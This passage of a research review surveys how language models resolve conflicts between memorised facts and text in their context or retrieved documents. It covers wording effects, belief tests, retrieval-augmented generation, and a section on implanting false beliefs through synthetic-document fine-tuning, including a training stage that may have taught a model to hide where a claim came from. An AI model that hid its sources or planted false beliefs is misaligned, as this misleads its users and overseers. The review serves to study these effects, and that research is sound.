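| Company's headquarters | 7 | 0.77 | +0.1 | +12.1 | −2.4 |
| Company's founder | 7 | 0.81 | −11.1 | +17.1 | +2.8 |
| Official language | 58 | 0.43 | −31.8 | +10.0 | −18.1 |
| All | 24 | 0.53 | −12.7 | +20.9 | −5.0 |

Larger models answered from memory more often for every kind of fact. But the correlation with size was weakest for capitals and official languages, which models with at least 1.4 billion parameters could recall at least 85 percent of the time when no false statement was present. Small models often didn't know the other facts, as with the book authors mentioned earlier. Pythia's overall recall rose from 13 percent in the smallest version to 53 percent in the largest. Larger models may therefore seem to rely more on memory in large part because they know more facts.

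Size also predicts little within some model families. Larger Pythia models answered questions about company headquarters from memory less often than smaller ones. On capitals, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia preferred the false answer 29 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the 12-billion-parameter version.

Post-training did not consistently raise or lower the share of answers that came from memory. It lowered the share by 12.7 points on average in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in Ministral-3 Instruct. On book authors, individual models changed much more, with a drop of 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B and a rise of 61.6 points in the 8-billion-parameter Ministral-3 Instruct. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model the same raw text, without the markers that normally separate a user's turn from the assistant's, and the ten-token limit kept the reasoning models from reasoning before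 they answered. A deployed assistant may therefore behave differently.

The researchers estimated how common each country's name is in web pages, Wikipedia and news. They then checked each model for a rank correlation of at least 0.3 between a name's frequency and answers from memory, and for a gap of at least 5 percentage points in such answers between the most and least common tenths of countries. Seventeen of the 31 models met both conditions. Pythia-12B gave the true capital in 10.9 percent of prompts about the rarest countries and 74.5 percent of those about the most common ones. Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, showed no such trend, giving the true capital in 11.4 and 9.3 percent respectively.

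Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations. Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with Pythia's 300 billion, and may have learned even rare capitals so well that frequency no longer matters. Alternatively, the word counts may not match Qwen3's training text, which is not public. A third possibility, for some of the models, is that they gave too few memory answers for a frequency effect to appear. Qwen3-14B almost never gave one with this question wording, whatever the country. But this doesn't explain every case, because the pretrained version of the same model gave memory answers 20 to 32 percent of the time and also showed no upward trend.

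Frequency matters little in some newer models as well. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one plain false statement before each of 450 PopQA questions, sorted by how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 percent. In four of the five models tested, the rate was at least 94 percent even for the most popular third of subjects. In the fifth, Llama 4 Maverick, it fell from 94.7 percent for the least popular third to 72.0 percent for the most popular. Popularity made a clear difference in the other four only after the model had committed to its own answer.

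Jeripity Venkata selected the questions by popularity and kept those that a model couldn't answer alone. That filter inflates the rates for obscure subjects but is less likely to explain the rates for popular ones. A single sentence from no named source is poor evidence against a well-known fact, so the models probably weren't treating it as evidence. They may have taken it as a premise that the user wanted them to accept.

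### Facts that change over time

*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that models gave up permanent facts more easily than changing ones, whereas a rational reader would do the reverse. Its dataset contains 2,500 static facts, 2,495 temporal facts and 694 disputable ones. The researchers measured how much a fact changes by the number of edits to it on Wikidata, a public database. Three models of about 7 billion parameters answered each question without a passage, with a real passage, and with a version of that passage that supported another answer.

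Marjanović and colleagues called a model "persuaded" if the passage changed its answer to the passage's answer, and "stubborn" if it repeated its earlier answer against the passage. Llama-2 was persuaded in 78.4 percent of static cases and 61.0 percent of temporal ones, and stubborn in 6.2 and 9.4 percent. The remaining replies were neither. The researchers also scored how far each passage shifted the meaning of ten sampled answers. Among the temporal facts, this score correlated at −0.27 with the number of edits and at only about 0.1 in magnitude with popularity. It had practically no correlation with semantic entropy, which measures how widely the sampled answers differ in meaning. The number of edits was also the strongest predictor of persuasion in a regression, although the predictors together explained only 14 percent of the variation.

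Their explanation is that training text contains competing versions of a changing fact, which make the answer harder to shift. But without a passage, Llama-2 answered only 13 percent of the static questions and 10 percent of the temporal ones correctly. In many "persuaded" cases, the model was therefore learning an answer it had lacked, sometimes from the real passage.

The edit count is a doubtful measure too. Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, point out that the "temporal" facts include who directed a film, which doesn't change after the film is made. Edits to such entries may only correct a mistake or replace one name with a synonym. Of the 2,495 temporal facts, 1,369 had an edit count of 2.

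Dey and colleagues compared DynamicQA with MuLan, a dataset that had led to the opposite conclusion. MuLan classifies facts by the kind of relation, such as an office that different people hold in turn. Its creators, Fierro and colleagues, selected facts that the model answered correctly and confidently, then told it to imagine that the answer was different. When Dey and colleagues repeated this experiment, Llama-2 Chat adopted the new answer for 52 percent of changeable facts and 39 percent of permanent ones. They also confirmed the DynamicQA result.

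They then applied each study's method to the other's data. Among MuLan's facts, the changeable ones were easier to update by either method. Among DynamicQA's facts, the temporal ones were harder to update in three of four models, even by MuLan's method. The disagreement therefore comes mostly from which facts each dataset counts as changing. MuLan's sorting by relation is closer to the ordinary meaning of "changeable", but its result did not hold for every model. In Google's Gemma 3 family, changeable facts were easier to update in the 4-billion-parameter version, while the 1-billion and 12-billion versions showed almost no difference.

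Confidence might explain part of the pattern. In MuLan, Llama-2 Chat was more confident about permanent facts (0.76 against 0.62), and those facts were harder to update. In DynamicQA, it was more confident about temporal facts (0.61 against 0.60), and the temporal facts were harder to update. But the second gap is tiny, and the two Gemma models that showed no difference in updating were also clearly more confident about permanent facts.

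Jeripity Venkata tested popularity and edits together, using conversations in which the models had first given their own answers. The two measures were unrelated (a correlation of −0.002), so popularity is no substitute for stability. Popularity predicted resistance, but the number of edits had no effect. He suggests that this differs from DynamicQA's result because his questions concern stable facts, while DynamicQA's include facts that change. This is not fully convincing, because Marjanović and colleagues took their static and temporal questions from the same collection, PopQA. A simpler difference is that they counted edits to the fact itself, while he counted edits to the subject's whole entry, and a film's entry can be revised many times without any change to its director.

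### Question wording and surrounding text

The wording of the prompt can have a larger effect than any of these. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the same false statement about a capital and changed only the words that led up to the answer. With the usual question-and-answer format, Qwen3-14B preferred the true capital in 0.0 percent of prompts. When the prompt instead continued with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name, that rose to 95.0 percent. Qwen3-32B went from 2.1 to 95.2 percent, while GPT-2 models changed by only 7 to 16 points. The paper's abstract gives the largest change from wording as 80 points, but the body reports the 95-point change for Qwen3-14B.

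The new wording adds no evidence about Poland and doesn't change how reliable the false statement is. A rational reader could change its answer this much only if it took the wording as a sign of what the user wanted. That is possible here, since "of course" suggests that the next words are common knowledge, while a question right after a statement looks like a reading exercise. Because wording alone can change the answer this much, a low share of answers from memory in one format is a poor measure of how well the model knows the fact.

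Repeating the false statement also had a strong effect, even though a sentence that the same source repeats word for word adds no new evidence. When the statement appeared twice in a row, every Pythia model preferred the false capital in 85 to 97 percent of prompts. Pythia-12B had been close to even after a single statement.

The researchers also changed the statement to say that the capital was *not* the named city. Pythia-12B's preference for that city fell from 51 to 9 percent, so the negation had some effect. The smallest Pythia model still preferred the city in 97 percent of prompts, compared with 96 percent before, so it was probably just copying the name.

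The coherent passages, which were about 120 tokens long, had the most consistent effect. They raised the share of context answers in every model, by a median of 19 points. The increase was only 1 point in two GPT-2 models, which already followed the short statement more than 90 percent of the time, and 57 points in the pretrained Qwen3-8B.

The effect of unrelated text was much less predictable. When the researchers put 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question, Pythia-2.8B's context answers rose from 29 to 93 percent. When the same paragraph came before the statement, the figure was only 41 percent, so the added length alone doesn't explain the rise. In other model families, the paragraph often lowered context answers, by 28 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 in the smallest pretrained Ministral-3.

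## Following a document and believing it

When a model reads that the capital of Poland is London and then answers "London", it is natural to conclude that the text changed what the model believes. Belief need not mean anything like human experience here. It means that the model treats a claim as true when it answers questions, draws conclusions and carries out tasks. A belief that came from the context would last only as long as the context did. The argument for such a belief has four premises:

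1. Without the text, the model answers "Warsaw", which shows that it believed Warsaw was the capital.
2. With the text, the model answers "London".
3. It is answering the same question both times, namely which city really is the capital.
4. A model answers that question according to what it believes.

A closed-book test supports the claim about the earlier belief, and anyone can check the new answer. The assumption that the question stayed the same is weaker. A teacher who asks about a passage usually wants to know what it states, and pupils who know the passage is wrong still answer from it. A model may interpret a prompt in the same way. "London" would then be a correct report of the document, and the model could still treat Warsaw as the capital for every other purpose. The large effect of question wording on Qwen3-14B, described earlier, fits this explanation.

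It is also doubtful that a model always answers according to its beliefs, since sycophancy or simple copying can produce the same reply.

If a model is only reporting the document's claim, it should return to its original answer when told to use its own knowledge, and a silly document should change its answer as effectively as a sensible one. If the document changed the model's belief, sensible documents should be more effective, and the claim should also influence tasks that never mention the document.

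### The same document under different instructions

Sun and colleagues tested this by keeping the facts the same and changing the task. They took questions from two datasets in which real passages support different answers. A model might believe that boulders thrown up by an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A passage that attributes the grooves to Mars's gravity is a plausible contradiction. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the passages to create implausible contradictions. One rewrite attributes the grooves to a dance party that a witch held for tiny aliens.

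The five tasks were to copy the sentence that answers the question, to answer only from the passage, to answer only from memory, to combine the passage with memory, and to answer from two passages that disagree. In every task except copying, the model wrote an explanation and then chose one of four options. The table shows accuracy when the prompt told the model to ignore everything it had been given and answer from its own belief. The answer from memory always counted as correct.

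| Model | Passage agrees with memory (%) | Plausible contradiction (%) | Implausible contradiction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.2 | 33.7 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.6 | 18.4 | 51.4 |
| OLMo2-13B | 57.5 | 31.6 | 50.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | 55.7 | 11.9 | 31.2 |

These results are hard to explain if the models were only reporting the passage's answer. Their instructions were not to do that, and a model that mistook the task for a reading exercise should have followed the dance party passage as readily as the one about Mars's gravity. Plausible passages seem to have influenced what the models treated as true. If so, some of the "errors" may not be errors, because the task was to give the model's own belief, and the new answer would be an honest one from a model that the passage had persuaded. Changing its answer could even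 be reasonable, because the plausible passages were real and the datasets accept both answers.

Another possible explanation is that an absurd option is easy to rule out in a multiple-choice test. But the effect of adding reasons also suggests persuasion. When Sun and colleagues extended the plausible passages by explaining why their answer was right, accuracy on the memory task fell further in all five open models, from 25.7 to 4.1 percent in Qwen2.5-14B. Repeating the original passage to the same length helped models answer from the passage but distracted them less than the explanation did when they had to answer from memory. Stricter instructions made little difference. Mistral-7B gave the memory answer in 15 percent of cases with a neutral instruction and in 23 percent when told that it "MUST" rely only on its own knowledge.

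Even when told to answer only from the passage, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its memory. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with its memory. The paper calls this the largest gap of any model, but it also reports gaps of 36 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 46 for Qwen2.5-14B. Contradictions did little harm when the model only had to copy a sentence.

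The task of combining both sources could have shown whether models keep the document's claim separate from their own, since a model that does so can give both answers and attribute each one. When the document contained a plausible contradiction, the five open models chose exactly those two answers at most 2.1 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompt only told them to list every choice they considered correct, not to report what the document stated and what they would have answered without it.

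Interference from memory also causes the grading errors mentioned earlier. A model that judges another's answers against a reference should accept the reference even if it is false. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o and two people grade 50 answers. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was 0.90 between the two people and averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and a person. In one case, a passage claimed that people can treat a toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The reference answer was simply that home treatment is possible, but GPT-4o marked a matching answer wrong because the advice was dangerous.

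That example could reflect a trained aversion to harmful advice more than a conflict over facts, and 50 answers are too few for a precise comparison. The researchers suspect that stronger models could be worse judges, but they didn't test GPT-5.2 as a judge. Still, anyone who grades answers about recent events or invented scenarios should check whether the judge marks down answers that report the source correctly.

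Responses to questions without a factual answer are also evidence that models don't simply report what a document says. In Triedman and Shmatikov's tests, which used neutral prompts, arguments in the context often changed a model's position. But for every model they tested on the full set of issues, even one-sided arguments had no effect on some issues. One-sided arguments against a TikTok ban moved Llama 3.1 8B 12.2 percent toward supporting the ban, whereas a model that simply repeated its documents would have moved toward opposing it.

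### What a model has already answered

The false statements in Jeripity Venkata's experiments gave the models much less evidence. Each was one sentence, such as a claim that David Nutter directed a film that Gus Trikonis actually directed. Most models accepted these sentences almost every time. He then added the model's own answer to the prompt in two ways. In one version, the user's message quoted the answer ("You said...") before giving the false sentence. In the other, the answer appeared as the model's own earlier turn, and the user replied with the false sentence.

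| Model | False sentence alone: false answer (%) | User quotes the model's answer (%) | Answer in an earlier turn (%) | Told to use its own knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

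An earlier turn made Claude and GPT-5.5 noticeably more resistant, mostly on well-known subjects. Claude gave false answers 95.3 percent of the time for the least popular third of subjects and 71.7 percent of the time for the most popular third. This fits the earlier suggestion that models treat a lone sentence as a premise of the question. They may weigh it as evidence only after the conversation contains a competing answer.

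The paper attributes the difference to the structure of the conversation, but the version with an earlier turn also added the words "New source disagrees" before the false sentence. Those words mark the sentence as disputed, which could make a model more careful even without an earlier answer. The earlier turn also puts the memory answer into the context, where the model can copy it. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model's answer reflected a belief or consistency with the text of the conversation.

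The last column comes from 100 of the questions, which each model answered under two different instructions with the same false sentence in the prompt. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer in 100 percent of the replies that gave either the true or the false answer. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer in 6.1 percent and DeepSeek V3 in 70.8 percent. For GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini, the false answers clearly depended on the instructions, as expected of a model that reports a document without believing it.

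The test isn't decisive, because the own-knowledge prompt also warned that the document "may contain errors". A reader who had believed the document could reasonably stop believing it after that warning. It would be cleaner to ask for the true answer without commenting on the document's quality.

The headline percentages also leave out replies that matched neither answer. The paper's breakdown by popularity implies that GPT-5.5 gave the false answer to 5 of the 100 questions. Its headline figure of 6.1 percent is 5 out of 82, so the other 18 replies must have matched neither answer. The same calculation gives 34 unmatched replies for Claude and 49 for Gemini. Gemini therefore gave its memory answer in only 45 of 100 cases, although it rarely gave the false one. Some of the unmatched replies may be scoring failures, because the scoring program ignored words shorter than six letters and would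 have missed short surnames.

The study is also a preprint by one independent researcher. The models answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly on their own, and the questions they got wrong stayed in the test. The reference list gives the wrong authors for the studies by Longpre and colleagues and by Du and colleagues. The safety discussion gives 94.6 percent as the rate at which GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence on well-known facts after answering in an earlier turn, but the results table gives 71.0 percent for those facts and 94.6 percent for obscure ones. The drop under the own-knowledge instruction is too large for these problems to explain, but the smaller differences need replication.

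GPT-5.5 resisted a false sentence far better than GPT-5.2 resisted a plausible passage, even though both were instructed to answer from their own knowledge. The models, question formats and warnings differed, and the passages were better evidence than a bare sentence.

### Who makes the claim

A reader who cares about the truth should also consider who is making a claim. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on multiple-choice questions about common sense and arithmetic. Before each question, the prompt included a claim about the answer from the user, one from a document, both or neither. The user and document claims followed matching templates, so they differed mainly in attribution.

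They measured each source's influence with an odds ratio, the factor by which a correct claim multiplies the odds of a correct answer. For GPT-4o-mini on the common-sense questions, this factor was 12.1 for a user's claim and 18.4 for a document's, so the user's influence was 0.66 times the document's. This user-to-document ratio was below 1 in 39 of 54 combinations of model and dataset and averaged 0.895. It ranged from 0.43 for a small Qwen3 model that reasons before answering to 1.55 for the pretrained Llama 3.1 70B.

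This ratio covers only correct claims, but wrong claims showed a similar difference. Models that had been right on their own kept their answer 41 percent of the time when a user made a wrong claim and 31 percent when a document did. Post-training seems to strengthen the preference for documents. In the Llama models, the average ratio fell from 1.19 to 0.85 after post-training, so the preference shifted from users to documents. In Qwen3, it fell from 0.95 to 0.84.

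The effect of the source nearly disappeared when Li and colleagues replaced the short template claims with more natural ones that fitted the question. The average ratio rose from 0.85 to 0.97 for common sense and from 0.84 to 0.99 for arithmetic. Models may have learned that published text is more reliable than a stranger's opinion, but if they were judging claims by source, the source should still have mattered when the claims were more natural. They seem to have responded more to how convincing the text was than to its source.

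Telling a model to use only its own knowledge didn't fully stop it from accepting outside claims here either. With this instruction, Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode kept a correct answer against a wrong claim 56.5 percent of the time, up from 45.3 percent. When its own answer was wrong, it still accepted correct claims about as often as before, which is useful but doesn't follow the instruction. The models could reply only with a letter, so the experiment can't show whether they would have said that the answer came from the document.

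### From a claim to its consequences

A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should not only repeat the number but also set that temperature when it writes software for an oven, and expect bakeries to need better protection against burns. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of belief with 24 false claims, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. To put a claim in the context, they had Claude write 20 system prompts that were as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best.

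The study used three kinds of task. Some were practical jobs for which the claim mattered, such as writing the oven software. Others were questions about the claim's effects that didn't mention the claim itself. The rest were rough numerical estimates that depended on the claim, such as what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. A second model judged whether each reply fitted the false claim or the truth. The prompted model usually applied the false claim in all three kinds of task, except when the claim was absurd, so its use of the context went well beyond copying an answer.

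The prompted model held to the false claims much less reliably when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told it to scrutinize what it had learned, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the false claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted model often went back to the correct answer, and they conclude that its underlying belief had not changed.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tested whether models attribute such claims to the prompt. They put a false statement between markers labeled "facts" in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. One statement was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. They then asked the model for a travel itinerary for Canada's capital or an estimate of its elevation. They counted a reply as belief only if it relied on the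 false statement and never named the prompt as its source, even in the model's written reasoning.

By this measure, the unmodified model almost never believed the statement. When its answer agreed with the statement, it nearly always mentioned where the statement came from. In a simpler test with 80 false statements, its answers agreed with the statement 30 percent of the time, but they agreed without mentioning the prompt only 8 percent of the time.

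This helps explain how a model can work out the consequences of a claim without believing it. Slocum and colleagues counted any reply that fitted the false claim, and a reply can do so while attributing the claim to the prompt. But naming a source doesn't imply disbelief, since people often mention the newspaper where they read something they fully accept.

Sutradhar and Roger therefore also examined the network's internal activity with a Jacobian lens, which translates the activity of a middle layer into the words it is pushing the output toward. In the unmodified model, words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared well above their normal level when the prompt contained a false statement. Because this model rarely asserted the statements as its own knowledge, they had it process replies written by a modified version. Some of the increase could therefore be a reaction to those replies,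 although readings taken from the prompt alone gave similar results.

Slocum and colleagues got a different result using a probe, a simple classifier they trained to tell true statements from false ones by the network's activity. For most prompted claims, the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. The two studies differ in model size, the persuasiveness of the prompt and the method of reading the network, so they don't directly contradict each other. A carefully written system prompt may have a deeper effect than a bare statement. Neither result shows that a model would represent an ordinary retrieved document as true.

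### Facts implanted by fine-tuning

For comparison, researchers can also train a false claim into a model's weights. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a model writes thousands of articles, textbook pages and other texts as if the claim were true, and developers continue training the target model on them. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 such documents per claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

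The fine-tuned model applied the false claims in the practical tasks and estimates, as the prompted model had. It also kept most of them when challenged, and sometimes tried to convince its opponent. More reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B rarely abandoned implanted claims, even when it thought for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. In one case, it acknowledged that 350°F was the usual advice for cakes but still chose 450°F.

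Implanted claims that contradict basic knowledge were less stable. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The model seems to have held both laws after training and used whichever one the task called for.

A stricter probe also detected many implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues put 20 false and 20 true claims into Llama 3.1 8B and searched for any pattern that separated the false ones from true statements. The probe missed only the most plausible false claims: all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. It may have detected the style of the synthetic documents, so detecting a claim doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The same caution applies to the prompted claims, which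 the stricter probe could also detect.

Sutradhar and Roger combined the two methods. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, with each document preceded by its claim between the "facts" markers. This was meant to teach the model to treat whatever appeared between the markers as true, including claims it had never seen in training. On simple questions about new claims, the share of replies that counted as belief rose from 9 percent in the unmodified model to 65 percent after training on 100 claims and 86 percent after 10,000. The count of words for falsehood fell to about the same level as for true statements.

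This training changed how the model used claims that were still only in its prompt. But those claims didn't withstand objections as well as claims implanted in the weights. A second stage of training rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, and the share counted as belief rose again. The researchers point out that this stage may have taught the model to hide the source without changing how deeply it accepted the claim.

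### What would count as belief

Each of these tests can mistake something else for belief. A model can apply a claim without believing it, just as readers of a novel can work out what follows from its events without thinking that any of them happened. Resistance to challenge may reflect stubbornness rather than belief, because someone who learned a fact from one document should give it up when told that authoritative references contradict it. Readings from inside the network depend on what the probe has learned to detect, and two reasonable probes can disagree about the same claim.

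The tests are more informative together. A model can be said to believe a claim from its context to the extent that three things are true:

- It relies on the claim in tasks where the user plainly wants the truth about the world, including tasks that don't refer to the document.
- Its confidence changes with evidence about the claim, such as the reliability of the source, but not with wording that only affects which question it is answering.
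- Its internal activity does not mark the claim as false while it relies on it.

The results for GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini suggest that a false sentence placed before a question usually doesn't produce belief by this standard. The models accepted such sentences about as readily for famous subjects as for obscure ones, and mostly stopped giving the false answer when told to use their own knowledge. After reading a detailed, plausible passage, GPT-5.2 often kept the passage's answer even when told to ignore it. This fits a change of belief, but Sun and colleagues didn't check whether the model would use that answer in another task. The plausible claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted by fine-tuning come closest to meeting the standard.

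A more direct test would hide the false claim in one of the files for a practical task, such as planning a trip or writing a program. The instructions would not mention the claim and would ask for a result that works in the real world. The experimenter could vary how reliable the file containing the claim appeared and see whether the model's decisions changed.

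## Conflicts in retrieval-augmented generation

In the experiments described so far, a researcher wrote or chose the text that contradicted the model, but in retrieval-augmented generation, software chooses the text. A typical system splits a collection of documents into passages of perhaps 100 words and uses a neural network to turn each passage into a vector. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too, finds the passages with the most similar vectors and gives them to the model along with the question. The model then writes an answer using both the passages and its own weights.

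Retrieval-augmented generation differs from the laboratory case in several ways. A search returns several passages, which can contradict each other as well as the model's memory. Some are about the right subject but don't answer the question. Often nobody has checked whether the passages are true. A passage may also well be right where the model is wrong.

A model's memory also affects its answers when there is no conflict. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) gave nine models up to 50 true sentences from a Wikipedia article and asked them to describe its subject. When the models received 30 or more sentences, about two-thirds of the statements in their replies followed from the supplied text. The researchers attributed the rest to parametric knowledge, although some of those statements were made up. Attaching documents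 to a question therefore doesn't ensure that everything in the answer comes from them.

### Many passages instead of one

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated Longpre and colleagues' name-swapping test with up to 100 passages per question. They took questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Their main model was Fusion-in-Decoder, a version of T5 that processes each passage separately and then draws on all of them to write the answer. As in the original test, they used only questions that the model answered correctly with intact passages. They then replaced the answer in every passage with a random name.

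When the researchers trained and tested the model with one passage, its memorization ratio M_R was 14.1 percent on Natural Questions and 34.8 percent on TriviaQA. With 100 passages, the ratios were 3.6 and 8.5 percent. In the 100-passage test, about a third of replies on Natural Questions and more than 40 percent on TriviaQA matched neither answer and so didn't count toward M_R.

The drop probably comes from what the model learned in training. The number of passages at test time doesn't explain it, because a model trained with 100 passages but tested with only one still had an M_R of 1.5 percent on Natural Questions. The top passage contained the right answer for only 48.5 percent of questions, while the top 100 contained it for 88.7 percent. A model trained on single passages often had to answer without help from the text, so it learned to rely on memory. Longpre and colleagues had seen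 the same effect when their training passages lacked the answer.

The model relied more on memory when the passages disagreed. On Natural Questions, about 17 of the 100 passages contained the answer on average. When Chen and colleagues replaced the name in a random half of these, the model gave the original answer 52 percent of the time and the substitute 25 percent. On TriviaQA, the figures were 59 and 15 percent. They conclude that the model uses memory to break ties, much as Xie and colleagues later concluded for newer models. But random names also make the altered passages less plausible, and the preference for the original answer weakened when Chen and colleagues used more realistic substitutes.

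The model also relied on only a few of the passages. Altering a random quarter of those that contained the answer changed its reply in about 8 percent of cases, compared with about 30 percent when the quarter with the highest retrieval scores was altered.

A model can have a low M_R without understanding its passages. In another test, Chen and colleagues edited the sentences around the answer so that they no longer supported it. For example, when the question was when the Buffalo Bills last won their division, a passage might now state that the 1995 team "did not win" it. Even when they edited every sentence containing the answer, the model still gave that answer 71 percent of the time after a negation and 87 percent after a change to the future tense. The model rarely produced the original name once that name was gone from the passages, so in this test it was probably copying a name of the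 right type, largely regardless of the verb.

### Documents that correct a wrong answer

*Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) reverses the name-swapping tests by examining cases where the model is wrong and the document is right. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues first asked five models questions from six datasets without a document and discarded the correct answers. A second model then checked that each remaining answer contradicted the real passage supplied with the dataset. For example, one model had answered that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, while the passage states that it was cholera. The researchers then asked the question again with the passage in the prompt.

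Models rarely ignored a correct document, but they misread it fairly often. Llama2-7B corrected its answer in 77.0 percent of cases on average, kept its old answer in 1.6 percent and gave a new wrong answer in 21.3 percent. Results for the larger Mixtral-8x7B were almost the same. The three main models kept their old answers in 0.1 to 6.2 percent of cases across all six datasets.

These low rates partly reflect the choice of questions. A wrong answer is often a guess, and a model should give up a guess more easily than a fact it has learned well. The prompt also told the models to extract the answer from the passage, which always contained it.

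A model was more likely to keep its original answer if the passage mentioned it, an effect Kortukov and colleagues call parametric bias. For example, one model answered "Beyoncé" when asked who was the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show. It kept that answer after being given a passage stating that Coldplay headlined the show, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. When Llama2-7B kept a wrong answer, the passage contained that answer in 32 to 88 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 5 to 28 percent across all conflicts.

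To test whether the model repeats its old, wrong answer because the passage mentions it, the researchers added that answer after the passage, under the label "Unrelated text". On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, Llama2-7B then kept 12.0 percent of its old answers, up from 0.4 percent, and its share of correct answers fell from 90.3 to 77.3 percent. Some of the effect may come from having any extra name next to the question. Adding a different wrong name would show how much is due to memory.

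The reverse experiment had a smaller effect. Masking the old answer in the passage reduced how often models kept it, by at most 1.8 percentage points. Accuracy hardly changed, because the models tended to give another wrong answer instead. These passages may simply have been hard for the models to read.

Parametric bias could be a problem for exactly the documents that a search is supposed to provide, because news of a change often mentions the old situation along with the new one. A report on the raid in Venezuela, for example, would naturally have named Maduro as the country's president.

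### What a real search returns

Kortukov and colleagues assumed that the search always finds a passage with the right answer. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues dropped this assumption in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024). They collected 1,329 claims that fact-checkers had already judged, searched for each on Google and Bing, and used a ranking model to pick the most relevant paragraphs. They also included the fact-checker's summary for each claim. Crowdworkers judged whether each of the 5,490 passages supported or refuted its claim. Half took no clear side or didn't contain enough information.

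The researchers compared this dataset, DRUID, with two artificial ones. CounterFact consists of short template sentences with altered facts, and ConflictQA is the set of mostly generated passages from Xie and colleagues. Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B judged each claim "True", "False" or "None", first without the passage and then with it.

To measure how much the passage affected the judgment, Hagström and colleagues divided each change in probability by the largest change possible in that direction:

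Δ = (P_with − P_without) / (1 − P_without) if the probability rose

Δ = (P_with − P_without) / P_without if it fell

The score for a passage is the average of the three changes, each counted as positive if it goes in the direction the passage supports and negative otherwise. It ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose a passage refutes a claim, and "True" falls from 0.6 to 0.2, "False" rises from 0.3 to 0.75, and "None" falls from 0.1 to 0.05. All three changes count as positive, so the score is (0.67 + 0.64 + 0.50)/3, or about 0.60.

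On the artificial datasets, supporting passages had a much larger effect than refuting ones. Refuting passages often had negative scores, meaning they moved the model away from the position they argued for. On DRUID, such negative scores were rare, and supporting passages had a smaller effect. In ConflictQA, supporting passages that shared more words with the claim had a larger effect, but in DRUID word overlap did little to predict a passage's effect. Other features, such as references to outside sources, also correlated only weakly with the score. Refuting passages from fact-checking sites were more effective than others, possibly because they address the claim directly.

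The design of the artificial datasets explains some of these differences. CounterFact was designed to produce conflicts in Pythia, and Llama2-7B generated the claims in ConflictQA, so each suits one kind of model. DRUID also has limits, because it covers only claim-checking and the researchers tested only two fairly small models on it. Still, an effect found in template sentences but not in web pages is a poor guide to how a search product will behave.

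Conflicts with memory may not be as rare in real searches as Hagström and colleagues, and later Augenstein, suggest. Llama 3.1 8B's own answer conflicted with 58 percent of the supporting passages in DRUID, compared with 97 percent of the supporting passages in CounterFact and 71 percent of the refuting passages in ConflictQA. Conflicts are less common across all retrieved passages because many take no clear side. DRUID's claims also come from fact-checkers, who pick doubtful ones, so searches about everyday matters might produce fewer conflicts.

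The newest model in these three studies, Llama 3.1 8B, dates from 2024. As described earlier, contradictions between a passage and memory still cause errors in GPT-5.2, a much more recent model. But those tests used passages from prepared datasets, so they don't show how often such a model would fail with ordinary search results.

### Two failures that trade off

A model with access to documents can fail by ignoring a correct document or by adopting a wrong one. Suppose that in every conflict either the document or the model's memory is right. The document is right in a share p of cases, and the model follows it in a share d of cases, whether or not it is right. The share of wrong answers is then

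E = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d

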